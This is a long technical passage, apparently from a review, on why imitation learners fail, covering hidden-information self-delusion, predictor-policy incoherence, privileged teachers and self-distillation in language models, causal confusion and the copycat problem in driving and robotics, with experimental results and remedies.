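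The demonstrations still helped, because they taught the model the ten fixed bits. Random play almost never opens the lock, so a model that starts without demonstrations has almost no successes to learn from.

The false confidence fades because the flips in the model's own games, unlike those in the expert games, don't depend on the hidden code. An ordinary prediction from the model's own games is therefore already a prediction about interventions. If the frog-game model played 100 rounds and trained on the results, it would find a frog in about half its boxes and learn the correct figure of 50 per cent. Its training error would rise, because its own games are harder to predict than an expert's. Douglas and colleagues observed such a rise on the smaller padlock.

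Unlike counterfactual teaching, this procedure doesn't need an expert. It does need real outcomes and a hidden fact that is drawn afresh, independently of the model's moves. Both are easy to arrange with a simulated padlock. The experiment confirms the mechanism in a three-layer network, but it can't show how much of a large language model's false confidence has this cause, or how many attempts it would take to remove it. Douglas and colleagues name full-scale language models as the next step.

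### Expecting a weaker player to finish the game

The same paper describes a related error that can occur even when no fact about the world is hidden. It arises when a model learns from many players of different skill and then has to pick moves that lead to a win.

In the three-card game, a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Choosing diamonds all three times always wins, so it is the best plan. Any sequence that starts with hearts wins half the time, and every other sequence loses.

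Suppose the training data come from players who choose at random. Half of them start with diamonds, and a quarter of those go on to complete the set, so 1/8 of all games are wins that began with diamonds. Half start with hearts and win half the time, which gives 1/4. If we ask the model how winners begin, it correctly answers

P(diamonds first | win) = (1/8) / (1/8 + 1/4) = 1/3

and an agent that acts on this answer starts with hearts two times in three. Yet the agent would never have wasted a start with diamonds. Once it has chosen diamonds, the only winning continuation is two more, so it would choose those with certainty. The 1/3 reflects how badly the random players finished.

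Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. The model predicts the results of a first move as if an average player from the data would make the remaining moves, but the agent itself will make them. As a result, the agent is too cautious and avoids plans that require several good moves in a row.

Retraining also helps here. If the agent plays and then learns only from the games it wins, the odds of starting with diamonds double with each round of retraining, because starting with diamonds now wins twice as often as starting with hearts. The figures below follow from the rules of the game.

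| Player | Starts with diamonds | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players in the data | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Model asked for a win | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one round of retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two rounds | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three rounds | 4/5 | 9/10 |

Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges on the best policy in finite games with a win-or-lose reward at the end. For a game with a single move, the probability of an action a after k rounds is proportional to

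π₀(a) × P(win | a)ᵏ

where π₀ is the policy in the original data. Better actions gradually crowd out worse ones, but an action that has zero probability at the start stays at zero for ever.

The error matters for return-conditioned agents, which choose actions by conditioning on a high score. The best-known design is the Decision Transformer. Even when such a model has every relevant fact, it can misjudge a good first move because other people usually followed it with bad ones.

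The team tested this by training a Decision Transformer on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses and asking it to win against an opponent who moved at random. With a win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5, the model averaged 0.71 when it moved first and 0.62 when it moved second. Two rounds of training on its own games raised these scores to 0.83 and 0.68. These gains agree with the theory, but the model still dropped many points against a very weak opponent. The measured incoherence also didn't fall consistently, though the theory guarantees a fall only in the limit.

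Douglas and colleagues also suggest that developers might keep such flaws on purpose to limit what a powerful model can do. Similarly, the blog post *predictive model agents are sort of corrigible* argues that agents built from predictive models don't maximise a goal and wouldn't resist certain kinds of shutdown.

### Teachers who never press the button

An action with zero probability is a serious problem when the demonstrator never needs to look for anything, as is true of teachers trained with full access to a simulator. In *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs* (2020), Warrington, Lavington and colleagues studied what students learn from such teachers in two small grid worlds. Each step loses 2 points, reaching the goal earns 20, and hitting a hazard loses 100.

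In Frozen Lake, the weak ice lies at a random spot near the middle of the lake. The teacher knows the spot and walks past it. The student can't see the weak ice, so it should go round the lake. But it learns to walk straight across because the teacher never goes round.

In Tiger Door, a button reveals where the goal is. The teacher already knows, so it never presses the button. The student therefore never learns to press it and heads straight for a place where the goal might be.

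*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, by Weihs, Jain and colleagues, gives an example with doors. One door hides a prize of 1 and opens with a code, which is always the same, so a student could learn it by trial and error. The other doors need no code. One of them, chosen at random in each game, hides a prize of 2, and each of the rest carries a penalty of 2. The teacher knows which door has the bigger prize and opens it at once. With four doors, a student that copies this opens one of the three unlocked doors at random and earns (2 − 2 − 2)/3, or about −0.67 on average, when it could have earned 1 by using the code.

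| Task | Teacher | Best possible for the student | Student trained by imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 10.66 | 4 | −26.6 |
| Tiger Door | 6 | 2 | −54 |
| Doors | 2 | 1 | −0.59 |

The students in the two grid worlds learned on-policy, with the teacher naming an action in each situation they reached. This kind of training removes self-delusion, but it didn't help here because the advice was wrong for someone who lacked the teacher's information. A teacher's advice is reliable only if the student can tell which situation it applies to. The padlock model instead got the real outcomes of its own moves, which are informative whoever makes the moves.

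Warrington and colleagues express this as a condition. If the student can reproduce every one of the teacher's actions from its own inputs, imitation produces the best possible student. If it can't, even a small difference between the two can greatly reduce the student's reward, because a single step on weak ice loses more than the rest of the walk can gain. They think this condition is unlikely to hold in practice.

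They also simulated a car passing a parked truck. In half the trials, a child runs out from behind the truck. The teacher knows whether the child is there, so it slows down when there is a child and otherwise drives at the speed limit. A student with only a forward camera can't tell the two cases apart until the child appears, and by then it may be too late to stop. The student should approach slowly every time, but the teacher never slows down when there is no child, and the student that imitated it often hit the child.

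A student can learn poorly even when the teacher knows only slightly more. Weihs and colleagues varied how far the teacher and student could see in a two-dimensional search task. Students learned to search almost optimally when the teacher saw exactly as far as they did, but did much worse when the teacher saw a little further.

### Changing the teacher, or listening to it less

All of the remedies add something beyond the teacher's advice, usually a score or practice in the environment.

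Weihs and colleagues let the student ignore the teacher where imitation is hopeless. Alongside the student they train an auxiliary policy purely by imitation, using the student's inputs. In each situation they measure the distance d between the teacher's action probabilities and those of the auxiliary policy, and give imitation the weight

w = exp(−αd)

where α is a constant. Reinforcement learning from the task's reward gets the remaining weight, 1 − w. Where the auxiliary policy can reproduce the teacher, the student mostly imitates, and elsewhere it learns mostly by trial and error.

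In the door task, this method scored the full 1 point. Pure reinforcement learning scored 0, and the usual combinations of imitation and reinforcement learning scored −0.17 at best. Starting with imitation can be worse than not imitating, since the student must first unlearn the habit of opening unlocked doors and then find the code by chance. The results were more mixed in realistic simulated buildings. When the student had to reach given coordinates, the method succeeded in 88 per cent of attempts, compared with 79 for reinforcement learning and 77 for imitation. When it had to find an object, it succeeded in 30 per cent, slightly below reinforcement learning at 32 but well above imitation at 14.

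Warrington and colleagues change the teacher instead. Their method, adaptive asymmetric DAgger, repeats three steps:

1. The student acts, sometimes mixed with the teacher, and the program records the results.
2. The teacher adjusts its policy to raise the reward that a student imitating it would get.
3. The student imitates the adjusted teacher.

The teacher gradually gives up shortcuts that the student can't copy. In Frozen Lake, it learns to walk round the lake, although it could cross safely. The method reached the best possible student score in both grid worlds, and its car avoided the child. The method needs a simulator, a reward and a teacher that can change, so recordings of people can't serve as the teacher.

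Vuorio and colleagues leave the expert's recordings unchanged and have the student infer the missing fact from its own exploration. At each step, the student acts on its latest estimate as if it were true. In the version of Ant where the robot must run to a hidden goal, a single noisy reading doesn't reveal the direction, so the robot may set off the wrong way. Vuorio and colleagues think this is why DAgger stayed slightly ahead on that task, since DAgger's expert can also teach the robot how to recover. Their method suits tasks where the student discovers the missing fact as it goes along. In Tiger Door, the student would have no reason to press the button, because no recording shows an expert pressing it.

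Another option is to give the extra information to a critic. In actor-critic learning, the actor chooses actions and the critic estimates how good they are. Only the actor is needed after training, so the critic can use the full state while the actor sees only its ordinary inputs. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) notes that this design is widely used to train robots in simulation. The actor never copies someone who already knows the answer, so it can discover that looking is useful. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) applies the idea to information-gathering behaviour, using extra sensors during training to judge which actions turned out better than expected. The actor still has to come across the useful action, though, and in Warrington and colleagues' grid worlds an informed critic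 wasn't enough to train a good actor within the time allowed.

### Language models taught by a copy that has the solution

Since early 2026, many researchers have trained language models with a similar method, called on-policy self-distillation. The teacher and the student are the same model, but the teacher also gets extra material, such as a worked solution. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews the method's use in mathematics. The student writes an attempt, and at each point in it the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

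This gives the student feedback on every token, while ordinary reinforcement learning may give it only a right-or-wrong mark at the end. Robert and Qader report that the original experiments raised a small model's score on AIME25, a mathematics competition, from 36.7 to 43.9 per cent. They also warn that the competition has only thirty questions and that 43.9 was the best of several scores taken during training. The final score was 41.1.

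To see how the extra material changes the lesson, we can compare the probability of a token with and without the solution:

log [P(token | problem, solution, text so far) / P(token | problem, text so far)]

This is positive for tokens that the solution makes more likely and negative for those it makes less likely. As Robert and Qader explain, it tends to be negative for words such as "wait" and "maybe", because a model that has the solution has little reason to hesitate. But the student needs to hesitate, because that's how a reasoning model drops a bad approach and tries another, much as the padlock player needs to try another combination.

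Unlike the padlock, a mathematics problem contains everything needed to find its solution, so the student lacks only the reasoning. In principle, the student could work out what the teacher knows, but only by doing the searching that the teacher skips.

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured the change on 100 problems. Working alone, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model used about 13,000 tokens per answer, including 182.5 words from a list of ten that signal doubt. Given the full solution, it used about 1,900 tokens and 8.8 such words. Doubt words were also about a third as frequent per token, so shorter answers explain only part of the drop.

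The team then trained the model on 800 correct answers, either all written without help or all written with the solution at hand. Its score on AIME24, the previous year's competition, fell from 54.8 per cent to 51.0 after training on the unaided answers, and to 20.2 after training on the others. Since every answer was correct, the harm came from how the model had reached them. On-policy self-distillation with the full solution also lowered the AIME24 score, by about 40 per cent. Reinforcement learning from final answers raised it slightly.

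Kim and colleagues tested whether the missing doubt was a cause by running ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty on the ten words. Scores fell, though by less than under self-distillation, which suggests that suppressing doubt explains part of the harm. But the penalty also made answers shorter, so the test can't fully separate the effect of expressing less doubt from that of writing out fewer steps.

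Skipping the search is sometimes harmless. On a chemistry set with only six types of question, self-distillation gave shorter answers and better scores than reinforcement learning. When Kim and colleagues used it to train models on 128 mathematics problems or fewer, the models also learned quickly, but they did worse on unfamiliar problems. A student doesn't need to search when the test closely resembles its practice problems, just as the padlock clone wouldn't need to if all 15 bits were fixed.

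A stronger teacher doesn't remove the problem. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) used a 4-billion-parameter model to teach a 1.7-billion-parameter one. The student improved whether or not the teacher had the solution, but it improved less and wrote shorter answers when the teacher had it. The teacher was the same in both cases, so the solution must have made the difference.

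Having the solution also doesn't reliably make the advice better. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) took about 150 places where a student had made a mistake and compared ways of choosing how to continue. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, letting the informed copy choose raised the success rate from 57 to 63 per cent. At 4 billion parameters the gain was under one percentage point, and at 8 billion the informed copy did about one point worse. Some models may not benefit whatever the teacher is given. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), changing the answers supplied to the teacher didn't stop one reasoning model from getting worse.

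Robert and Qader suggest a rule from robotics that it is safe to give the teacher extra information if the student can reconstruct it from its own inputs. In *Learning by Cheating*, a driving system from 2020, the teacher had an exact map of the traffic and the student had a camera. This worked because the camera image showed most of what was on the map. For language models, the rule implies that hints are better than answers. In a comparison by Yu and colleagues that they review, a student scored 63.0 on exam questions when its teacher had no extra material, 59.5 when the teacher had the final answer, and 71.3 when the teacher had a list of steps without the calculations. The teacher was a stronger model in that experiment, so the same ranking may not hold for a model that teaches itself.

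## The brake light on the dashboard and why more inputs can mean worse driving

An imitator can also fail when its inputs contain everything the expert used, because they contain other things too. The standard example is a thought experiment from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019). Two identical neural networks learn to drive by cloning. The first gets a view of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The second gets a view of only the road. Both predict the recorded driver's actions well, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

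The paper calls this error causal misidentification, though later work mostly calls it causal confusion. The clone treats something that merely accompanies the expert's actions as their cause. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains that the expert's inputs are fully observed in this setting, and that the only unknown is which of them the expert used. This differs from most of the other cases here, such as the ant maze, where a wind that nobody recorded made the compass misleading.

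### How an effect comes to look like a cause

In the causal diagram of de Haan and colleagues, the state at each moment has several parts, such as a pedestrian's position and the brake light. Some parts have arrows to the expert's action, and the rest are nuisance variables, which don't affect it. The previous state and action both have arrows to every part of the present state.

If a pedestrian was in the way a moment ago, the driver was probably already braking, so the light is on now. The pedestrian is probably still there, so the driver keeps braking. The light and the present braking are therefore correlated, although neither causes the other. P(brake | light on) is high, but switching the light on by hand would not make the driver brake, so P(brake | do(light on)) is the driver's usual rate of braking. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) proposes building this distinction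 into the goal of cloning, so that the clone learns what the demonstrator would do if someone put them into a given state.

An example with invented numbers shows why ordinary testing misses the error. Suppose that in every 250 frames of video, a pedestrian blocks the road for 50 frames in a row, the driver brakes in exactly those frames, and the light shows whether the driver was braking in the previous frame.

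| Pedestrian | Brake light | Frames | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the way | Off | 1 | Brakes |
| In the way | On | 49 | Brakes |
| Absent | On | 1 | Drives on |
| Absent | Off | 199 | Drives on |

The rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong in only two frames, or 0.8 per cent. A network that looks for pedestrians and misjudges 2 per cent of frames scores worse. Testing on held-out recordings gives the same ranking, because a human driver controlled the light in those too. But when a clone that learned the light rule drives, the light is off at the start, so the clone doesn't brake and the light never comes on. The clone misses all 50 frames in which it should have braked.

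Held-out error can mislead in practice as well. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared it with success in 930 trials of a robot arm picking up a ball. Two models, trained on 200 demonstrations each, had almost equal held-out errors (4.98 and 5.11), but one succeeded in 38 per cent of trials and the other in 73 per cent. Nearly all the difference came from trials in which the arm never moved. Held-out demonstrations can't reveal that failure, because the demonstrator always moved.

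### Adding the previous action to the input

To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues gave clones the expert's previous action as an extra input, standing in for the brake light. They used MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the Atari games, they printed the previous action on the screen as a number. The comparison clones had the same design and demonstrations, but no information about the previous action.

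All the clones predicted held-out actions almost perfectly. Those with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never caught up. In Pong, the extra input lowered both the prediction error and the game score.

The recordings alone didn't show which inputs to drop. In MountainCar, the nuisance variable shared 0.65 bits of information with the expert's action, more than one of the two real causes (0.38) and nearly as much as the other (0.71). Standard causal discovery methods would check how much information each input adds about the expert's action once the previous state and action are known. Here each added less than 0.03 bits, because the previous state and action in MountainCar exactly determine the present state. These methods would therefore rule out all three inputs as causes.

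De Haan and colleagues cite *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* by Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) as evidence from more realistic driving. That team cloned the built-in navigation system of the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The clones received the view from the car and an overhead plan of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. Some versions of the plan also showed the car's own recent path.

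| Overhead plan | Recent path shown | Prediction error | Distance between interventions | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with the car | No | 0.989 | 269.0 | 3.38 |
| Turns with the car | Yes | 0.834 | 144.9 | 6.49 |
| North always up | No | 0.969 | 235.9 | 2.46 |
| North always up | Yes | 0.853 | 96.7 | 6.60 |

Wang and colleagues call the prediction error "perplexity", but it is the average negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions, so lower is better. De Haan and colleagues reproduce the top two rows. When given history, the clone predicted the expert better but drove about half as far between interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions. Collision rates varied a lot between runs, but the same pattern appears with the north-up plan.

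The table doesn't show which part of the history made driving worse, and Wang and colleagues blamed overfitting to the expert's data. They also found that adding a road map made driving worse, but the map didn't improve prediction, so it may only have added irrelevant information.

### Searching for the inputs the expert used

If each of n inputs may be a cause, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. De Haan and colleagues train one network to cover all of these sets, rather than a separate network for each. For each training example, they draw a random list G of n zeros and ones, set the inputs marked 0 to zero, and give the network the remaining inputs and G. After training, they can choose any G and get a policy that relies only on the inputs marked 1.

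They then search for the right subset by trial runs:

1. Draw a subset G with probability proportional to exp(w · G), where w holds one weight per input. All the weights start at zero, so every subset is equally likely.
2. Let the network act for one episode using that subset, and note the total reward.
3. Fit the weights to all the rewards so far by linear regression, and repeat.

At the end, the search keeps the most probable subset. When an expert is available, the search can use the expert's answers instead of rewards. The program finds situations where the subsets lead to the most different actions, queries the expert about those, and favours the subsets whose actions match the answers.

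The linear model makes the search practical. Thirty inputs have about a billion subsets, but the model needs only 30 weights. It treats each input as adding a fixed amount to the score, though, so the search could miss a pair of inputs that help only in combination.

On MountainCar and Hopper, the search used trial runs to identify the true causes, and within tens of episodes the clones scored nearly as well as those that had never seen the previous action. GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. The search also found the right inputs on both tasks by questioning the expert, and it beat DAgger when both were limited to the same small number of questions. DAgger needed hundreds of answers on MountainCar, and tens of thousands on Hopper, to reach similar scores. Dropout, which hides random inputs during training but uses all of them afterwards, also helped on both tasks, but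 much less than the search did.

On the Atari games, trial runs removed the whole penalty in Pong and UpNDown and part of it in Enduro, while dropout helped only in UpNDown. Asking the expert questions didn't work on any of the three, and de Haan and colleagues suspect that agreement with the expert is a poor substitute for the game's score. Relying on trial runs makes imitation less appealing, since someone has to be able to score the result.

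The method also needs disentangled inputs, in which each number describes a separate feature of the scene. If one number mixes the pedestrian with the brake light, no subset of the inputs can keep one and drop the other. For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues trained another network to compress each image into 30 or 50 roughly separate numbers, and this compression alone reduced performance somewhat. When they deliberately mixed the inputs in MountainCar, the score fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert questions. They describe their test settings as simpler and more synthetic than real driving.

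*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argues that a search can work without disentangled inputs. A simulated two-armed robot learned to pass a cube from one hand to the other while six irrelevant cubes lay on the table. When the experimenters removed the irrelevant cubes, an ordinary clone's success rate fell from 89 to 23 per cent. A clone that used the subset search succeeded 82 per cent of the time.

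But a random subset reached 48 per cent, so much of the gain came from training with hidden inputs rather than from finding the right ones. Varying the number, position and colour of the irrelevant cubes during training did better still, reaching 91 per cent, but needed more varied demonstrations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no search can cover every subset of the image's 153,600 features.

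Other remedies use different information to identify which inputs matter. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting state and masks the inputs that could mislead the learner, without a reward or further help from the expert. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where human demonstrators looked.

### Is the problem causal at all?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, reject the causal diagnosis because the supposed confounder, the previous state and action, is in the recorded data. If the imitator sees every variable that matters, P(action | state) = P(action | do(state)), and cloning learns the right policy given unlimited data, a flexible enough model and recordings that cover every situation.

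In the brake-light table, for example, the light is misleading on its own, but the light and the pedestrian together determine the right action in all four rows. A clone that fits every row will brake for a pedestrian when the light is off. A clone goes wrong only if it fits that row poorly, which can easily happen because the row makes up only one frame in 250.

In their account, the problem is covariate shift, a difference between the inputs in training and the inputs in use. Feedback from the clone's own errors makes this worse, and DAgger was designed to counter that drift. If a clone errs in 1 per cent of recorded situations and drives for 100 steps, plain cloning could in the worst case lead to an error at every step, while the corresponding bound with DAgger is one error in total.

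Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes. In the easy one, the model can represent the expert's policy exactly, so more data is enough. In the hard one, it can't, and the clone also reaches situations the expert never visited, so someone has to ask the expert again. In the middle one, the model is imperfect, but the recordings include at least a few examples of every situation the clone will reach. They propose a family of methods for this regime, called ALICE, which needs a simulator but no more help from the expert. One version runs the clone in the simulator and weights each recorded situation by how often the clone meets it divided by how often the expert did.

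In the example, a clone that follows the light meets "pedestrian, light off" in 50 frames out of 250, while the expert met it in one. Weighting that frame by 50 raises the measured error of the light rule from 0.8 to 20 per cent, so retraining then favours looking for pedestrians.

The two diagnoses lead to different predictions. If the clone has mistaken what causes the demonstrator's actions, dropping the nuisance input should help, and more recordings of the same kind may not. If the problem is covariate shift, a well-trained clone with enough data can keep the input, and training in situations that its own actions create should make the input harmless or even useful.

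Spencer and colleagues repeated several of the standard tests with more thorough training. On MountainCar, adding the previous action did not hurt the clone's performance. It scored −107.8 without the extra input and −105.4 with it, against −99.6 for the expert. They conclude that earlier failures came from weak optimisation and unsuitable models. But the extra input lowered the average score on Walker2d, a two-legged robot, from 5,349 to 4,451, and also lowered the average on Ant, though results on both tasks varied widely between runs. They did not report a test of Hopper with the previous action, so their results do not challenge that part of the original evidence. Because plain cloning did well on these benchmarks, ALICE could show little improvement.

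More recent driving results support keeping the input and changing the training. In *DriveMLP*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave planners the car's own motion, including its speed, acceleration and steering angle. This lowered the driving score of a cloned transformer from 61.25 to 54.76 and that of a simpler cloned network from 54.90 to 53.64. They then trained the simpler network by letting it drive in a simulator and rewarding it for staying close to the recorded human trajectory. With this training, the same inputs raised its score from 78.79 to 90.38, so deleting them to prevent the confusion would have lost that gain. The result fits Spencer and colleagues' prediction, but Canevaro and colleagues attribute it to the network learning better causal relationships. Driving in a simulator is also a form of intervention, because the network's own actions set the car's speed.

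A robot experiment points the other way. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 cm high. When the robot received readings of its arm position as well as camera images, it succeeded in all 30 trials at that height but in none at 72 or 90 cm. Without the readings, it succeeded in all 30 trials at 72 cm and 17 of 30 at 90 cm. Wider-angle cameras raised the 90 cm result to 29 of 30.

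Zhao and colleagues call this overfitting. The experimenters caused the shift by changing the table, so feedback from the robot's earlier mistakes can't be the main explanation. More recordings at 80 cm wouldn't have helped either, because the arm's height and its position relative to the table always matched in them. The guarantee for cloning doesn't apply, since the recordings don't cover the situations in the test. Removing the readings worked because the cameras already showed what the robot needed.

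Both sides, including Spencer and colleagues, agree that cloning could fail even with unlimited data if the confounder were missing from the record, as happens in the frog game. When the record is complete, what the problem is called matters less than whether the missing combinations of inputs can be collected, simulated or avoided. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, consider the problem "a standing hazard" under either name.

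Guo and colleagues' own example is a small module that learns to correct a large robot model from a human operator's interventions. Its target is the operator's action minus the large model's action. If the module also receives the large model's action as an input, it can cancel that action, and then it has to learn the operator's whole behaviour from a few corrections. They prove that training the module this way is equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch. They attribute the failure to causal confusion, although the proof doesn't show that the module would act badly if it had plenty of data. They left the input out, and with two hours of human data the robot's success rate at inserting a plug into a socket rose from 10 to 53 per cent.

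## Copying the previous action, from cars to robots with memory

Engineers can remove the brake light from a clone's inputs. But a clone that receives two successive camera frames can infer the demonstrator's previous action from them, and then there is no single input to remove. An imitator given recent history learns to repeat the previous action instead of responding to the scene. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this error the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, and consider it the most common form of causal confusion.

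Their example is a car that waits at a red light and drives off when the light turns green. Suppose the recording has 100 time steps, and the driver brakes for the first 60 and accelerates for the other 40. A policy that always repeats the last action gets only step 61 wrong, and it would do about as well on held-out recordings of the same kind. On the road, though, the policy repeats its own last action instead of the driver's, so a car that starts with the brake on never moves. It gets stuck much as the bandit player does when it keeps choosing the same arm, although here no fact needs to be hidden.

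Wen and colleagues expect the problem when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the imitator can recover past actions from its inputs. The first condition is easy to meet. In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) found that the controls hardly changed from one frame to the next in 69 per cent of cases in CARLA100, a set of 100 hours of simulated driving.

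The second condition would no longer hold if the imitator saw only the current frame, but a single frame doesn't show how fast the car ahead is moving, or the pedestrian who was visible a moment ago and is now behind a van. The imitator needs history for this information, and the same history reveals the last action.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, trace reports of this problem back to 2006 work on off-road driving by Muller and colleagues. Bansal and colleagues (2018) responded to it by randomly hiding the history while training their driving system, ChauffeurNet. Codevilla and colleagues (2019) called it the inertia problem, because a stopped car would not start again, and reduced it somewhat by also training the network to predict the car's speed. In such cases, as with the Grand Theft Auto clones that saw their recent path, history often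 made the clone better at predicting held-out demonstrations but worse at driving, whereas ordinary overfitting would have made it worse at both.

### Testing for copying

Wen and colleagues train a small network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine actions, without the scene, and measure the error on held-out runs. They do this once for the expert and once for the imitator. If the imitator has learned to repeat itself, its actions should be easier to predict than the expert's.

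They tried this on six simulated robots from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The clones saw the joint positions in the two latest frames but not the velocities, so they needed both frames to tell how the robot was moving. On all six tasks the clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. The error in predicting the expert was about 3 times as large as the error in predicting the clone on HalfCheetah, 5 times on Reacher (a robot arm) and Walker2d, 8 times on Hopper and 38 times on Humanoid. One Walker2d clone fell over because its right knee kept repeating the same action when it should have bent, and some HalfCheetah clones never started to move.

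The more predictable a clone was relative to its expert, the less reward it tended to earn. This doesn't prove that copying caused the failures. A clone that learns the expert's average action is also more predictable, because it loses any random variation in the expert's behaviour. And a robot may move monotonously because it has already failed.

Chuang and colleagues tested this more directly. They took moments when a simulated car was moving and the clone's output was to keep driving, and replaced all the past frames with copies of the current one, so that the car appeared to be standing still. Although nothing in the scene was a reason to stop, an ordinary clone with history stopped in 41 per cent of cases.

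### Fixes that need only the recordings

The 2020 method is meant to remove information about the previous action from the network's memory. An encoder turns the recent observations into a list of features, e, and a decoder predicts the current action from e. A third network, the adversary, is trained to predict the previous action from e, and the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail.

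Done crudely, this would remove too much. Consecutive actions are usually alike, so features with no trace of the last action would say little about the current one. Wen and colleagues therefore also give the adversary the correct current action, which is why they call it a target-conditioned adversary. The encoder now gains nothing by hiding information that the current action already contains. It gains only by removing what the features reveal about the last action beyond that. With L for prediction error and α for a constant, the core of the objective is

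min over encoder and decoder, max over adversary: average of [L(decoder(e), aₜ) − α L(adversary(e, aₜ), aₜ₋₁)]

The full method also adds noise to the features and penalises the amount of information they carry, a technique known as an information bottleneck. The table gives average rewards. DAgger used 1,000 expert queries, except on Humanoid, where it used 500,000.

| Task | Clone, one frame | Clone, two frames | Two frames, with adversary and bottleneck | DAgger | Expert |
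|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,240 | 2,348 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,270 | 1,336 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 812 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −15 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,170 | 2,428 |

The second frame helped the ordinary clone on five of the six tasks, but adding the fix improved performance on all six. So a clone can have the copycat problem even when history improves its performance, and comparing it with a memoryless clone won't reveal the problem.

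On Hopper, using the adversary without the bottleneck raised the reward from 293 to 683, but made the error in predicting the expert's next action about eleven times larger. Choosing between the two policies by held-out error would therefore have selected the one with the lower reward.

The adversary worked poorly with camera images, as Wen and colleagues acknowledged. Their 2021 method leaves the network alone and changes how much each recorded moment counts. It first trains a small copycat policy that sees only past actions. The squared error of this policy at each step is the action prediction error:

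APEₜ = (copycat's prediction − aₜ)²

The error is large when the expert does something that can't be predicted from past actions, usually because the scene has changed. The method gives these moments, called keyframes, more weight when it trains the real imitator. If step 61 at the traffic light counts 50 times as much as any other step, the copying rule's weighted error rises from 1 per cent to 34 per cent.

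Wen and colleagues (2021) argue that cloning will favour copying the previous action whenever the share of keyframes in the data is smaller than the training error of the policy that drives best. Giving keyframes more weight raises that share. Spencer and colleagues propose a similar reweighting, but here the weights come from the recordings, so the method needs no simulator. With extreme weights, however, one car sometimes failed to stay in its lane. Mislabelled actions would also look like keyframes, so the method could make the imitator concentrate on mistakes.

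Chuang and colleagues change the structure of the network. One branch sees the history and learns to predict only the change in the action, aₜ − aₜ₋₁. Another branch sees the current frame, together with the features m that the history branch has found, and predicts the action itself. The second branch's training signal can't flow back into the history branch and teach it the shortcut. The aim is to maximise

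I(m; aₜ | aₜ₋₁)

which is the information that the features carry about the current action beyond what the previous action already tells. In practice the method maximises a lower bound on this quantity, which is what predicting the change amounts to. Knowing that the driver was braking a moment ago doesn't tell the network when the braking will end, so it has to look for something in the frames that does.

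In the test with a frozen history, this network stopped in 16 per cent of cases, compared with 23 per cent for keyframe weighting and 41 per cent for the ordinary clone. But leaving the previous action out of the history branch may not fully explain the improvement. When the researchers instead trained that branch to predict the previous action, the car still completed 47 of 100 test drives, compared with 52 for the proposed method and 34 for the ordinary clone. Presumably much of the benefit came from keeping the two branches separate.

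Another offline method, by Seo and colleagues (2023), uses an information bottleneck to limit how much information about past actions leaks into the network's features. Keyframe weighting instead changes how much each moment counts in training.

The 2021 and 2022 papers both tested their methods in dense traffic in CARLA, a driving simulator, without giving the clone its own speed as an input. The figures are successful drives out of 100.

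| Method | Wen and colleagues (2021) | Chuang and colleagues (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Clone, current frame only | 9 | 13 |
| Clone with history | 26 | 34 |
| History hidden at random in training | 25 | 36 |
| Adversary | 27 | 31 |
| Keyframe weighting | 37 | 42 |
| Predicting the change in action | not tested | 52 |
| DAgger | 28 | 43 |

### How far offline fixes can be trusted

None of these methods guarantees that the imitator will behave well once it acts on its own. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that their objective may not remove all information about the previous action. Even if it did, the imitator could still rely on other shortcuts, such as the action before that one or the time since the car stopped. Removing shortcuts also can't supply facts that are missing from the record.

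The methods train on recordings alone, but each has settings to choose, such as the adversary's strength or the weight on keyframes. The Hopper result shows that scores on held-out recordings can lead to the wrong choice, so someone probably has to test the candidate policies by having them drive before picking one.

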